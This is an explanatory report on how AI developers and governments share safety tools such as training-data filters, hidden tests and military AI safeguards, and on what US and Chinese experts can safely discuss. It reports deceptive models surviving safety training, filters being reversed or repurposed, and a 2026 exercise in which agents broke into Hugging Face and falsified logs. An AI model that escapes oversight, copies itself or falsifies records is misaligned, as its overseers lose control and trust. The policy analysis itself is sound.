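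The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the full collection. For the strictest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had caught, which was 8.4% of the main training data. They preferred removing too much to letting dangerous text through.

On the stricter test that hides the alternative answers, the filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear loss. Their resistance to attack was more impressive. When the researchers retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, the models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing safeguards. An attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which is still a modest cost for a company.

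Filtering doesn't help when someone supplies the missing knowledge. When a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a later stage of training that scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful text, could reduce this problem, but that no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the documents. They argue that a person who can find the right documents may not need the model much. That argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project in which the model helps to understand and combine many papers.

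The researchers also tried teaching a model false information about the subject, hoping it would resist retraining even better. This didn't convincingly help, and sometimes the model's scores went up. They suspect that even false text made the model more familiar with biology and so better at guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues released the filter's code, their training data and their models, including the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model adds little danger, because they had stopped improving it once it reached 50% on the public WMDP biology test. But WMDP's creators share the documents used to build the blocklist only with people who register for access. Most of these documents are ordinary published papers, so the restriction protects the selection rather than the contents.

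O'Brien and colleagues used the same collection to build the filter and later to attack the filtered models. Someone could also use the filter to collect documents on the forbidden subject, by running it over the public web and keeping what it rejects. Using the blocklist alone would leave the dangerous documents mixed with a great many harmless ones. A more precise filter does less damage to a model's general knowledge, but it would also give such a person a better collection.

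Commercial developers have been less open. Several companies had mentioned filtering their training data by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. Withholding these details keeps the blocklists from people who might misuse them, but it also means that a smaller developer who wants to filter has to start from the published research.

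### Filtering research in 2026

*Deep Ignorance* made filtering look practical, and researchers soon tried to make it more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) observes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. A filter that judges whole documents would discard a long history of medicine because of one worrying paragraph, while filtering by token removes only the paragraph. The paper also notes that most leading companies now use some basic filtering for safety.

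The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise considers filtering effective against some capabilities, including in open-weight models. But it warns that filters are costly to apply to very large datasets, make mistakes and can lower data quality. It also finds that they seem to work better against a broad field of knowledge than against a narrow behaviour.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 raise doubts about how long the protection from filtering lasts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences roughly as chatbots learn from text. It reports that attackers can reverse the filtering at relatively low cost. The researchers recognized that this finding could itself be dangerous, but published it because it shows that developers need other safeguards, such as controlling who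 can use a model or its data. They withheld the models, the removed data and the retraining code.

Yet the same paper's reproducibility statement says that the text and appendix contain everything needed to repeat the results. All the sequences come from public sources. A competent team could therefore redo the work, and withholding the files mainly means that it would need more time and computing power. The details that scientists publish so that others can check their results also make it possible to copy an attack.

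*DETER* (November 2026) tests a method that removes text on the unwanted subject from the ordinary data and also pushes the model away from predicting such text during the original training. The experiments use general medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. In the largest model, which has about a billion parameters, filtering alone gave little protection. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about as much text as a short novel, the filtered model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. With the new method, this took about 2.1 million tokens, which is still very little.

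These figures look far worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a larger model could answer specialist questions, while *DETER* measures how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper. A model may pick up a field's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts. *DETER* also cautions that results with medical knowledge in small models may not carry over to dangerous knowledge or larger models. A developer that used the method on dangerous documents would have to keep them and train on them, and others might want to steal the collection.

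Filters can also do harm without leaking anything. *Position* (2026), published in August as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, points out that a government can filter for historical events as easily as a company can filter for pathogens. Keyword lists are enough to remove particular facts, and better language models are making it easier to remove whole viewpoints. Someone who alters public data can even influence models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. Like RLHF, a filter is open to abuse because of its ordinary function. Hiding the blocklist wouldn't prevent this, because a censor would write a different one.

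### Sharing a tool and protecting its contents

Developers protected the contents of these tests and filters in three main ways, which differ in what the recipient gets and whom it has to trust.

| Method | What the recipient gets | What stays hidden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies | A complete tool that anyone can run | The most dangerous items | The proxy may measure the wrong thing |
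| Vetted access | The real tool, data or model | Nothing, once access is granted | A dishonest user may get in, or a copy may spread |
| Testing for the other party | The results | The test itself | One side has to open its model to the other |

Proxies suit untrusted recipients because the tool contains nothing worth stealing. How well they work depends on how closely they resemble the dangerous knowledge. WMDP's questions are fairly close to it, and the private set provided a way to check that. *DETER* uses general medicine, which is much further away, so the research is safe to publish but there is more doubt about what it proves. Even a good proxy becomes less useful as models improve, because more of them will correctly answer nearly every question on a public test. Evaluators will then need harder questions to tell models apart, and those are usually more dangerous to publish.

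Vetted access means that the owner checks who people are and what they want before giving them something it withholds from the public. Li and colleagues recommended combining it with unlearning. Ordinary users would get a model without the dangerous knowledge, while approved virologists and security specialists could use the full one. Otherwise the people who defend against attacks would lose as much as the attackers. Anthropic has similarly let some users work with models whose output its safety classifiers don't restrict. For filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

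The check is only as reliable as the owner's information about the applicant. Banks face the same difficulty when the law requires them to know their customers, and an AI company has less experience and weaker powers to investigate. A company can close an account that someone is misusing, but it can't take back documents that someone has downloaded, so a registration form protects WMDP's document collection less well than it protects a model that stays on a company's own computers. Vetting is even harder between rival countries, because each government would suspect that an approved researcher might pass the material on.

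When an expert party runs the test itself, as the NNSA did, it doesn't have to share the questions with the developer. But it needs access to the model. The developer can record any questions sent over the internet to its computers, and if the tester takes a copy of the model instead, the developer has to trust it with the weights. Anthropic could accept this from the US government, but a Chinese company probably would not. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. A mature version might let two sides that distrust each other run a test without revealing their secrets.

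A hidden test can still leak through its results. A developer allowed to submit unlimited versions of a model can keep the changes that raise its score, and so build the capability the test is supposed to detect. American scientists faced a version of this problem when they commented on Russian designs, since every objection revealed a little information. The tester can limit the leak by allowing few submissions and reporting only whether a model passed.

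Open-weight models are the easiest to test in this way, because the tester can download them without permission. An American agency could examine a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers and tell the developer only that it had found a serious problem, which would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon. The developer could fix the fault in its next model, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

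## Safety methods for military AI

An American agency can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but not the software that steers a Chinese drone, because armed forces keep such software secret. Each side therefore relies on its rival to find faults in the rival's own software. These faults endanger both sides, because a government that sees a rival's drone fire on one of its ships can't easily tell whether anyone gave the order.

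### When a malfunction looks like an attack

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes several ways unreliable AI could start a war. Drones have already played a part in tense incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. A government can order a human pilot to defend its territorial claims without starting a war, and expect the pilot to judge how to do that when a foreign patrol boat comes too close. An autonomous drone follows its programming, and its designers can't foresee every encounter, so it may work exactly as they intended and still start a fight its commander would have avoided.

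CNAS's claim that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance is out of date, because language models have become much better at interpreting loose instructions. But a weapon would have to interpret them correctly while an enemy jams its sensors or feeds it misleading data. Armed forces also have few records of real crises to train or test it on. The shortage is worst for systems that warn of a nuclear attack, because such attacks are so rare.

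Speed adds to the danger. If both sides hand decisions to machines to keep up with each other, two drones might exchange fire and trigger further automatic responses before any leader hears about the first shot. American writers call fighting at this pace "hyperwar", and some Chinese scholars call it a battlefield "singularity".

The side harmed by a military AI accident has to judge whether it was an attack. *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that militaries tend to assume the worst about each other's intentions. A government that has just lost a ship has little reason to believe the other side's claim of a software fault, since a deliberate attacker would make the same claim.

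A rival's carelessness can also make a country less careful. CNAS warns that a government may cut its tests short because it expects others to deploy first, and so bring about the race it feared. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

### Testing, limits and locks

Military engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does its job in the conditions it will face. They usually run the software through simulated missions, try it on a test range, and test it again after changes.

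Dangerous errors should be rare, which makes them hard to measure. If a drone completes n independent trials without one, a tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the drone makes fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 missions, the tester needs about 30,000 such trials. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a fleet that flies 1,000 missions has nearly a 10% chance of at least one dangerous error. These figures hold only in conditions like those of the trials, and an enemy will try to create different conditions.

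Limits on a weapon's use reduce the harm from errors that testers miss. A commander can confine a weapon to a certain area, a few hours or one type of target, and can require a person to approve its next step at set points. A weapon that spends days in a city, where civilians come and go, needs approval more often than one in the open sea. A tripwire is a software limit that blocks an escalation until a person agrees to it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that arms control experts wanted tripwires in the systems leaders use to command their forces.

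Safeguards against unauthorized use work like the lock on a nuclear weapon. An autonomous weapon with these safeguards checks that its orders come from an authorized person and resists attempts to change its key settings. This guards against thieves, hackers and disobedient officers. Controlling who can arm a nuclear warhead removes much of the danger because the warhead doesn't choose its own target, but an autonomous weapon can still choose the wrong target after an authorized launch. For example, a drone launched by its rightful owner might mistake a fishing boat for a warship.

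### Proposals to share them

Jason Matheny, the first director of CSET and later the head of RAND, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The original Permissive Action Link is a coded lock for nuclear weapons that American officials described to the Soviet Union in 1962. Matheny hopes to find an AI safeguard that a country would similarly want its rivals to have.

Matheny also served on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018. Its 2021 final report includes the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they expected Russia and China to break any promise they made. They also thought both countries were likely to test their systems less rigorously than the United States. They therefore wanted other ways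 to make these weapons less dangerous.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) recommended funding research on safeguards that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming advanced autonomous weapons. It advised that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China, if appropriate, to keep such weapons from spreading or escaping control. The commissioners expected safeguards to be less effective against makeshift weapons built from commercial parts, because a terrorist who builds his own drone can leave the safeguards out.

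An endnote to the recommendation raises the main difficulty. An equivalent of the PAL would have to reduce the risk of unauthorized or accidental escalation without greatly improving the weapon's military performance, and NSCAI did not know whether any such technology exists. It advised deciding case by case. (The endnote also says that the United States shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, about a decade after the episode that Ding describes.)

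Two of the commission's other ideas would require sharing less technology. Autonomous weapons could keep operating records that others can authenticate, and inspectors could check a sample if they suspected a violation. The owner would have to reveal what a weapon did on one occasion, but not how its software works. The United States, Russia and China could also agree on rules for autonomous systems that meet in the field, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. The commission cited Horowitz and Scharre in support of this proposal. They favour confidence-building measures more generally, such as notifying a rival of a military exercise, which make accidental war less likely and don't require much trust between the two sides.

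Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania had made a similar case two years earlier in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), a policy brief for CSET. They wanted the United States to work with China and Russia on selected problems of AI safety and security while competing with them elsewhere. They hoped this cooperation would correct misperceptions and prevent accidental escalation.

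### The case against sharing, and the replies

Imbrie and Kania acknowledge the main objection to joint work on safety, which is that it may make machine learning more reliable, and a rival could then deploy military AI sooner and use it more effectively. Safety is harder to separate from usefulness in a weapon than in a chatbot, because reliability is a large part of what makes a weapon useful. Russia reportedly sent unmanned ground vehicles to Syria that performed poorly. Better testing might have made them safer for bystanders, but it would also have made them more useful to the Russian army.

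Discussing failures also exposes weak points. Someone who reads that a drone's target recognition fails in fog, or when a vehicle has a certain pattern painted on its roof, knows how to make it fail. Guest and Williams give the example of a country that accidentally reveals that the AI running its critical infrastructure isn't robust, which shows rivals where to strike. Information about a system's limits can help an enemy just as much. An enemy who knows where a drone must turn back can wait beyond that point, and one who knows that it needs approval before firing can jam its radio.

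Governments can avoid much of this exposure by publishing a policy or a test standard without the test data. A standard might require every drone to be tested under jamming and retested after each software update. A foreign reader would learn what the army considers important, but not which drones failed or why. The standard should still be fairly general, because a detailed list of trials also shows which conditions the army has not thought of.

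A rival could still use the same standard to build more effective weapons. But as CNAS points out, armed forces already have strong reasons to want weapons that work, and a competent military hardly needs foreign advice to test them under jamming. A general standard therefore gives away little, though for the same reason it may not make the rival much safer. It would probably help most where engineers already know what to test but their superiors are in a hurry.

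Imbrie and Kania's objection is much stronger against sharing a good simulator than against sharing a requirement to carry out more tests. The requirement slows deployment, at least at first, while the simulator speeds it up because engineers can run thousands of trials cheaply and fix what goes wrong.

Sharing methods that mainly restrain a weapon also avoids the objection. A tripwire that makes a system wait for human approval reduces the risk of escalation and, if anything, makes the weapon slower in battle. This is close to what the commission wanted. But a state that expects to fight may not accept a slower weapon unless its rival does too, and neither can check whether the other has done so. An inspector could approve a drone's code, and the owner could install different software the next day. NSCAI judged that governments had no technical means to verify arms control for AI weapons,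 and recommended research to develop them.

### What governments have actually shared

So far, governments have mostly shared principles rather than techniques. The difference is easiest to see by comparing what a government can say in public with what a rival would need to copy the method.

| Purpose | A principle anyone can read | The technique behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | The army retests weapons after changes | Test scenarios, simulators and records of failures |
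| Limiting harm | Weapons act only in approved areas | How a drone knows its position under jamming |
| Preventing unauthorized use | Weapons obey only authorized users | The design of the lock and the handling of its codes |
| Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons | Only people decide on nuclear use | The layout of the command system and its software |

The best-known public policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive also calls for new testing after a weapon's software changes. An official in Beijing could copy this procedure from the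 published text but would learn almost nothing about how American engineers run a particular test or how well American weapons perform.

In 2021 NSCAI found little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures. This is hard to judge from outside, because a country may test its weapons carefully without publishing how. The major powers do share some principles. In 2019 a group of governmental experts meeting under a United Nations weapons convention agreed on 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China all belong to that convention.

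The most important statement between Washington and Beijing came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three years earlier, the commission had urged the United States to seek such a commitment from China and Russia. At the time, Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to say that their government would make one.

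Nobody can verify this promise, but NSCAI argued that it could still help, because a country that trusts others not to automate their nuclear forces has less reason to automate its own. The commission called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Strictly, in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by automating whatever the other does, so a promise would change nothing. Its argument fits what game theorists call an assurance game. Suppose a government gives the outcome in which both sides keep humans in charge a value of 3. Automating alone is worth 2, both automating is worth 1, and being the only side that doesn't automate is worth 0. If p is the chance that the rival keeps humans in charge, the expected values are:

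keeping humans in charge = 3p

automating = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

The first is larger when p is above one half. An unverifiable statement can therefore matter if it raises a government's confidence above that point. It can't help if leaders automate for other reasons, such as trusting a machine more than their officers to carry out a launch order. NSCAI mentions this possibility in another endnote.

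The Lima statement also does not address accidents caused by false warnings. Humans can keep control of the decision to launch and still rely on AI to detect incoming missiles. The commission thought AI should help with early warning because it could combine data from several sensors and rule out false alarms. But if software wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision. Preventing this would require testing the software, and the statement did not commit either side to share anything about its tests.

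By the summer of 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to resume official talks on AI. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts for seven years, says both countries fear "sleepwalking" into a conflict. His colleague Ryan Hass calls the one meeting under Biden "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas about its agenda. Hass thinks cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure, are the most pressing subject for new talks, and Edelman adds the risk of terrorists obtaining biological weapons. Both are mainly problems of misuse, and talks about them would not require the two militaries to discuss how they test their own weapons.

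The plans that followed in the autumn don't clearly cover military systems either. The exchange that Bessent expected in November concerns practices for testing advanced models before release. CSET has suggested that talks on testing could later extend to contacts between the two militaries. There is no public sign, however, that either country has given the other a technique for making military AI safer.

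The planned channel for reporting AI incidents may be more useful when a drone fires by mistake, because its owner could report the mistake within minutes. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe the report, and it would have more reason to believe it if the owner could send records that outsiders can authenticate, as the commission proposed in 2021.

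## What American and Chinese experts can safely discuss

A government can learn from a rival's incident report that something has gone wrong, but the report may not help it prevent the next accident. That would require experts from the two countries to discuss methods. Suppose a Chinese researcher at an unofficial meeting asks an American engineer how her company tests whether a model can copy itself onto another computer. The engineer has a reason to answer, because a model that escapes from a laboratory in Shanghai could reach computers in Chicago. But the test may include techniques that make a model more capable.

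Three publications suggest how the engineer might reply. In May 2024 Guest and Williams sorted topics by how likely they were to spread dangerous capabilities or reveal how advanced a country's systems are. By their approach, she could explain much of her test. In January 2025 RAND advised that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters altogether, which would limit her to procedures, such as who reviews the results and who can stop a release. In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against four risks. Their ratings support something in between, such as a shared standard for when developers should run the test.

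### Sorting topics by what they reveal

Guest and Williams ask whether people can discuss a topic without non-public technical details or non-public information about what a country's systems can do. Much of AI governance meets both conditions. Participants can compare how companies arrange outside audits. They can also discuss which risks need an international body, and whether a country needs one AI regulator, as in China, or several, as in the United States and Britain.

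A slightly different question, such as which risks regulators should tackle first, can expose sensitive information because someone may draw on what she has seen in an unreleased model. Even her emphasis can be revealing. If the Americans keep returning to AI-designed biological weapons, their Chinese counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models have become better at biology. Some participants may also reveal secrets on purpose to build trust. Guest and Williams suggest that a debriefing might help people notice when they have formed a skewed impression of the other side.

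Published research is safer to discuss. Researchers have shown, for example, that a deceptive language model can stay deceptive after standard safety training. Experts from both countries could spend a day discussing how developers should respond and reveal almost nothing. They would learn more if someone described strange behaviour in an unreleased model, but that would also disclose more about the model.

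The brief also recommends talks on preventing dangerous AI from spreading to others, for example through norms for publishing research or a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guest and Williams expect such talks to reduce proliferation overall, even if a little knowledge passes between the two countries. They would leave out the details of how companies guard their models' weights, because those details could help a thief.

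### Three technical fields that made the list

Guest and Williams name three fields in which they think experts can share technical insights at little risk. In all three, a technique may still reveal something about the system it was designed for.

Multi-agent safety aims to keep AI systems safe when they interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, fairly simple trading programs reacted to one another and share prices briefly collapsed. Neither country can solve this problem alone, since a failure may arise between an American system and a Chinese one. Guest and Williams expected the research to add little to capability because it improves how systems interact without changing the systems themselves. That was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because developers increasingly set many agents to work on one task. Anthropic's automated researchers, for instance, did better on sycophancy when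 they could share their results on a forum. Methods to stop agents from colluding are still fairly safe to explain, but methods to help them divide up work may make the whole group more powerful.

Power aversion means keeping an AI system from acquiring money, computing resources or influence that nobody told it to acquire. Such a system may be less capable, because it can't do tasks that require a lot of influence. A rival would therefore gain little military or commercial advantage from the technique. But the rival would also have little reason to use it, especially if it feared falling behind, so just explaining the technique may not prevent many accidents.

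The third field, anomaly detection, covers methods for noticing when a system behaves unusually, perhaps because it has received an input very different from its training data. Guest and Williams classify it as a safeguard that does not improve performance, and they note that false alarms can slow a system down. This seems right for a chatbot, but a drone that can recognize misleading sensor data is both safer and more effective as a weapon.

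These fields mainly concern accidents. Guest and Williams also consider techniques against misuse, such as filters that block requests likely to produce harmful content. These techniques don't make a model more useful, but the two countries disagree about what counts as harmful. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold core socialist values, and few Americans would consider it misuse to have a chatbot criticize those values. An American who explains a better filter should therefore expect the recipient to use it on political speech too.

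### Tests for escape and tests for attack

Guest and Williams divide dangerous capabilities into offensive ones, such as knowing how to build biological weapons, and evasive ones, which would help an AI system escape human oversight. Self-copying is an evasive capability, and they would let the engineer discuss the technical details of her test for it.

Their reason is that a rival could use the methods testers use to draw out a capability. If that capability is skill at cyberattacks, the rival could turn it against the United States. It is harder to see what the rival would gain from a system that evades everyone's control, including the rival's own.

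The engineer could explain, for example, that testers should allow for future improvements, because a model that fails to copy itself today might succeed with extra training or better software around it. She could also explain how to simulate the results of risky steps, such as sending a phishing email, so that the test harms nobody.

The brief allows exceptions in both directions. Sharing tests for offensive capabilities might also make sense if a rival seemed likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to attack. And there may be reason not to share some tests for evasive capabilities, because they could help people build better AI agents. Guest and Williams give the example of tests for autonomous replication by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

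The two kinds of capability have since become harder to separate. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, as VOA reported. An agent that can hide its tracks from its developer can probably hide them from a victim's security staff too. The engineer could still explain when to run her test and how to contain the model during it, but she would have more reason to withhold the prompts that made the model best at escaping.

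### Four research areas and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of rivals cooperating in a given area of research. The work might advance the world's most capable AI systems, help the rival more than the country in the lead, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. Their definition of cooperation includes both pursuing an agreed goal separately, as governments do after signing a joint statement, and doing the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested an OpenAI model.

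| Area | Advances the most capable systems | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

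Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers used to build or run it. An evaluator might try to find out what data a model was trained on, whereas a verifier checks whether the developer trained a given model on a given dataset. Both sides can know the claim in advance, so confirming it need not reveal anything else to either of them. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what countries could learn from flights over each other's territory by allowing only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

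Most of the remaining danger comes from how people do the checking. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems. A country that helps design the checking tool might build in a way to fake its own compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also make an exception for mathematical proofs about how a system behaves, since these could uncover properties its developers didn't know about.

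Protocols are the most suitable topic because they record what people already know. They include company safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do if a model becomes dangerous, and common definitions of an AI incident. Both countries have such documents. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, released a set of safety commitments in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies were the first to sign. The main drawback is that governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

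Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre for safety research, is riskier because the same chips can run a safety experiment or train a harmful model. A partner could also plant a backdoor, and building the infrastructure may require a country to reveal details of its existing systems. But partners who share a computing centre have a better chance of noticing if one of them misuses it. Software that only runs and scores tests, like the British government's Inspect, is much less risky.

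Evaluations are riskier to discuss because tests on weapons or hacking can help a rival build the capability or expose government secrets. A joint test might also give the rival access to the model itself. Tests for false or biased content avoid most of these risks. Evaluators could also usefully cooperate on testing multilingual models, since each side knows its own language and culture better. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise rivals to avoid evaluations or infrastructure altogether.

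### RAND's case for staying off technical matters

RAND's list of topics includes risk management, incident reporting, and the lessons each country has learned from setting up safety institutes. It also includes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a given level of ability, and red lines, which mark the point where a system's behaviour or ability calls for greater concern.

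RAND also thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing it. China had no official equivalent of the US AI Safety Institute, but RAND did not consider this an obstacle, because several Chinese institutions were already doing similar work.

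Non-technical talks also carry risk. RAND accepts that some of the topics it proposes could lead to risk compensation, for example if a company with a good risk management system felt ready to release more powerful models. But it expects these talks at least to keep the most sensitive technical details from a rival.

### How far to trust these judgements

All three publications rely on reasoning about what might leak. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare past projects to see how often cooperation had helped a rival, and they attach no probabilities to "minimal" or "moderate". Infrastructure and evaluations differ in only one cell of the table, which is too little to rank one above the other. Differences within an area can be much larger. Testing whether a model gives biased answers and testing whether it helps with nerve agents are both evaluations, but no government would treat them alike.

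The agreement among the three publications is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two of Bucknall's co-authors work at RAND, one works at the institute that published Guest and Williams's brief, and none of the co-authors lists a Chinese institution. The experts may well be right, but they belong to a fairly small circle and probably share some assumptions.

A bigger gap is that Bucknall and colleagues expressly leave out the benefits of cooperation in each area. This omission matters most for protocols. A protocol that contains only what both sides already know can't help a rival build a better model or teach it a new way to prevent accidents. It may still help by making managers insist on steps their engineers already know how to take. Verification helps governments trust an agreement, but so far Washington and Beijing have agreed to little about AI that an inspector could check.

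The engineer's test shows how non-technical talks can leave the danger of accidents unchanged. Suppose both governments adopt a rule that every developer must check whether a new model can copy itself. A Chinese company follows the rule, but its testers use weak prompts. The model fails to copy itself, though it would have succeeded with better prompts, and the company releases it. The danger is the same as before, and only advice about how to run the test would have revealed it. If the company had never planned to test for self-copying, the rule alone could have made a large difference.

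RAND's topics also soon raise technical questions. A promise to take precautions if a model can help make a biological weapon means little until someone decides how to measure that ability. Two governments could sign the same promise but test their models so differently that one of them would almost never have to act.

The best subject to discuss depends on why the rival's systems are unsafe. If its engineers know what to do but nobody makes them do it, a protocol is safer and more useful than a technical exchange. If they lack the know-how, a protocol won't help much. People outside Chinese companies often can't tell which is the case. Guest and Williams note that an expert survey of good practice they cite seems to have involved only Western institutions, so Chinese developers may have useful practices that Western experts haven't heard of.

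### What Chinese documents and officials add

Chinese scholars had proposed their own topics before the two governments first met on AI. Guest and Williams cite a Chinese article on what official talks could cover. They also cite an April 2024 interim report from Tsinghua University on its long-running unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution about AI and international security.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in what each country tells its own people. They read 44 policy and company documents in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and marked 430 passages about risks or ways to manage them. Two researchers separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, then settled their own differences by discussion.

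| Agreement | Risks | Ways to manage them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; poor cybersecurity; bias; systems that are fragile or hard to explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; liability |

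A subject can be unsafe to discuss even when both countries share an interest in it. Both worry about unreliable systems, for example, but more reliable systems are also more useful, especially to an army. On the other hand, Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak agreement on risk assessments and information disclosure, which are close to the subjects RAND recommends. The two sides may therefore have more to explain to each other on these subjects and find it harder to reach a common position.

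American and Chinese experts could easily misunderstand each other, for example about chemical weapons. CAICT tested models for hazardous chemicals as one of more than 20 items, and at first grouped this with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. American policy under President Biden focused on how much easier a model made it to build a weapon, compared with searching the internet. A model that refuses to name a banned substance but helps with each step of making it could pass the first test and fail the second. Experts could clear up this difference without revealing how to make a chemical weapon.

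A Chinese standards committee covered the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed it from a later draft. Chinese documents also discussed models that copy themselves or escape control, though far less than American ones did. Yet scientists from China and the West had by then agreed in Beijing on red lines that included autonomous replication and deceiving regulators. These are evasive capabilities, the only kind for which Guest and Williams would share the technical details of tests. Some Chinese experts have already said publicly that they want to prevent them, which makes the engineer's subject a better candidate for a technical exchange than most.

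The American half of the comparison is badly out of date. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis before the revocation. They argue that some American positions have outlasted the change of president, including export controls on advanced chips and a limited willingness to talk to Beijing.

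A list of safe topics doesn't resolve all of the Chinese government's objections. The government regularly criticizes the chip controls, and its Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. Chinese officials may therefore see a proposal to keep dangerous AI out of third countries as another attempt to protect an American lead. But they also worry about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, and China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits exports that could help other countries build nuclear weapons.

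### What American export rules allow

An American expert also has to obey US export law, which mainly distinguishes between public and private information. The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, generally don't apply to unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. They also don't apply to the results of research that scientists intend to publish, as long as the scientists haven't accepted limits on publication. An American company can therefore usually publish a safety method without a licence, even if Chinese experts will read it.

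Private help falls under different rules. If an engineer gives a Chinese citizen unpublished technology that the regulations control, she has exported it to China, even if they share an office in California. This is called a "deemed export", and the rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents. Whether she needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient and the purpose. Bucknall and colleagues mention that universities may ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to consult the Commerce Control List, which includes encryption software. Other rules restrict Americans' help with foreign weapons of mass destruction and some military intelligence work, even if the technology isn't on that list.

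The legal line between publishing a technique and explaining it privately doesn't match the line between safe and dangerous techniques. OpenAI could describe preference training publicly, while an afternoon of private advice on a much less useful method might need a licence. The rules thus make it easier to publish a technique, which nobody can undo, than to explain it to a few people. They also restrict tacit knowledge the most, because it passes mainly through private contact.

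American and Chinese researchers have still collaborated on ordinary research. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it had kept that position. However, most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### The official talks

Governments started these discussions later than researchers did. The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, the same year both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a meeting in Britain. Their officials held the first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more. At a summit in Seoul that month, China did not join the governments' statement, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' safety commitments.

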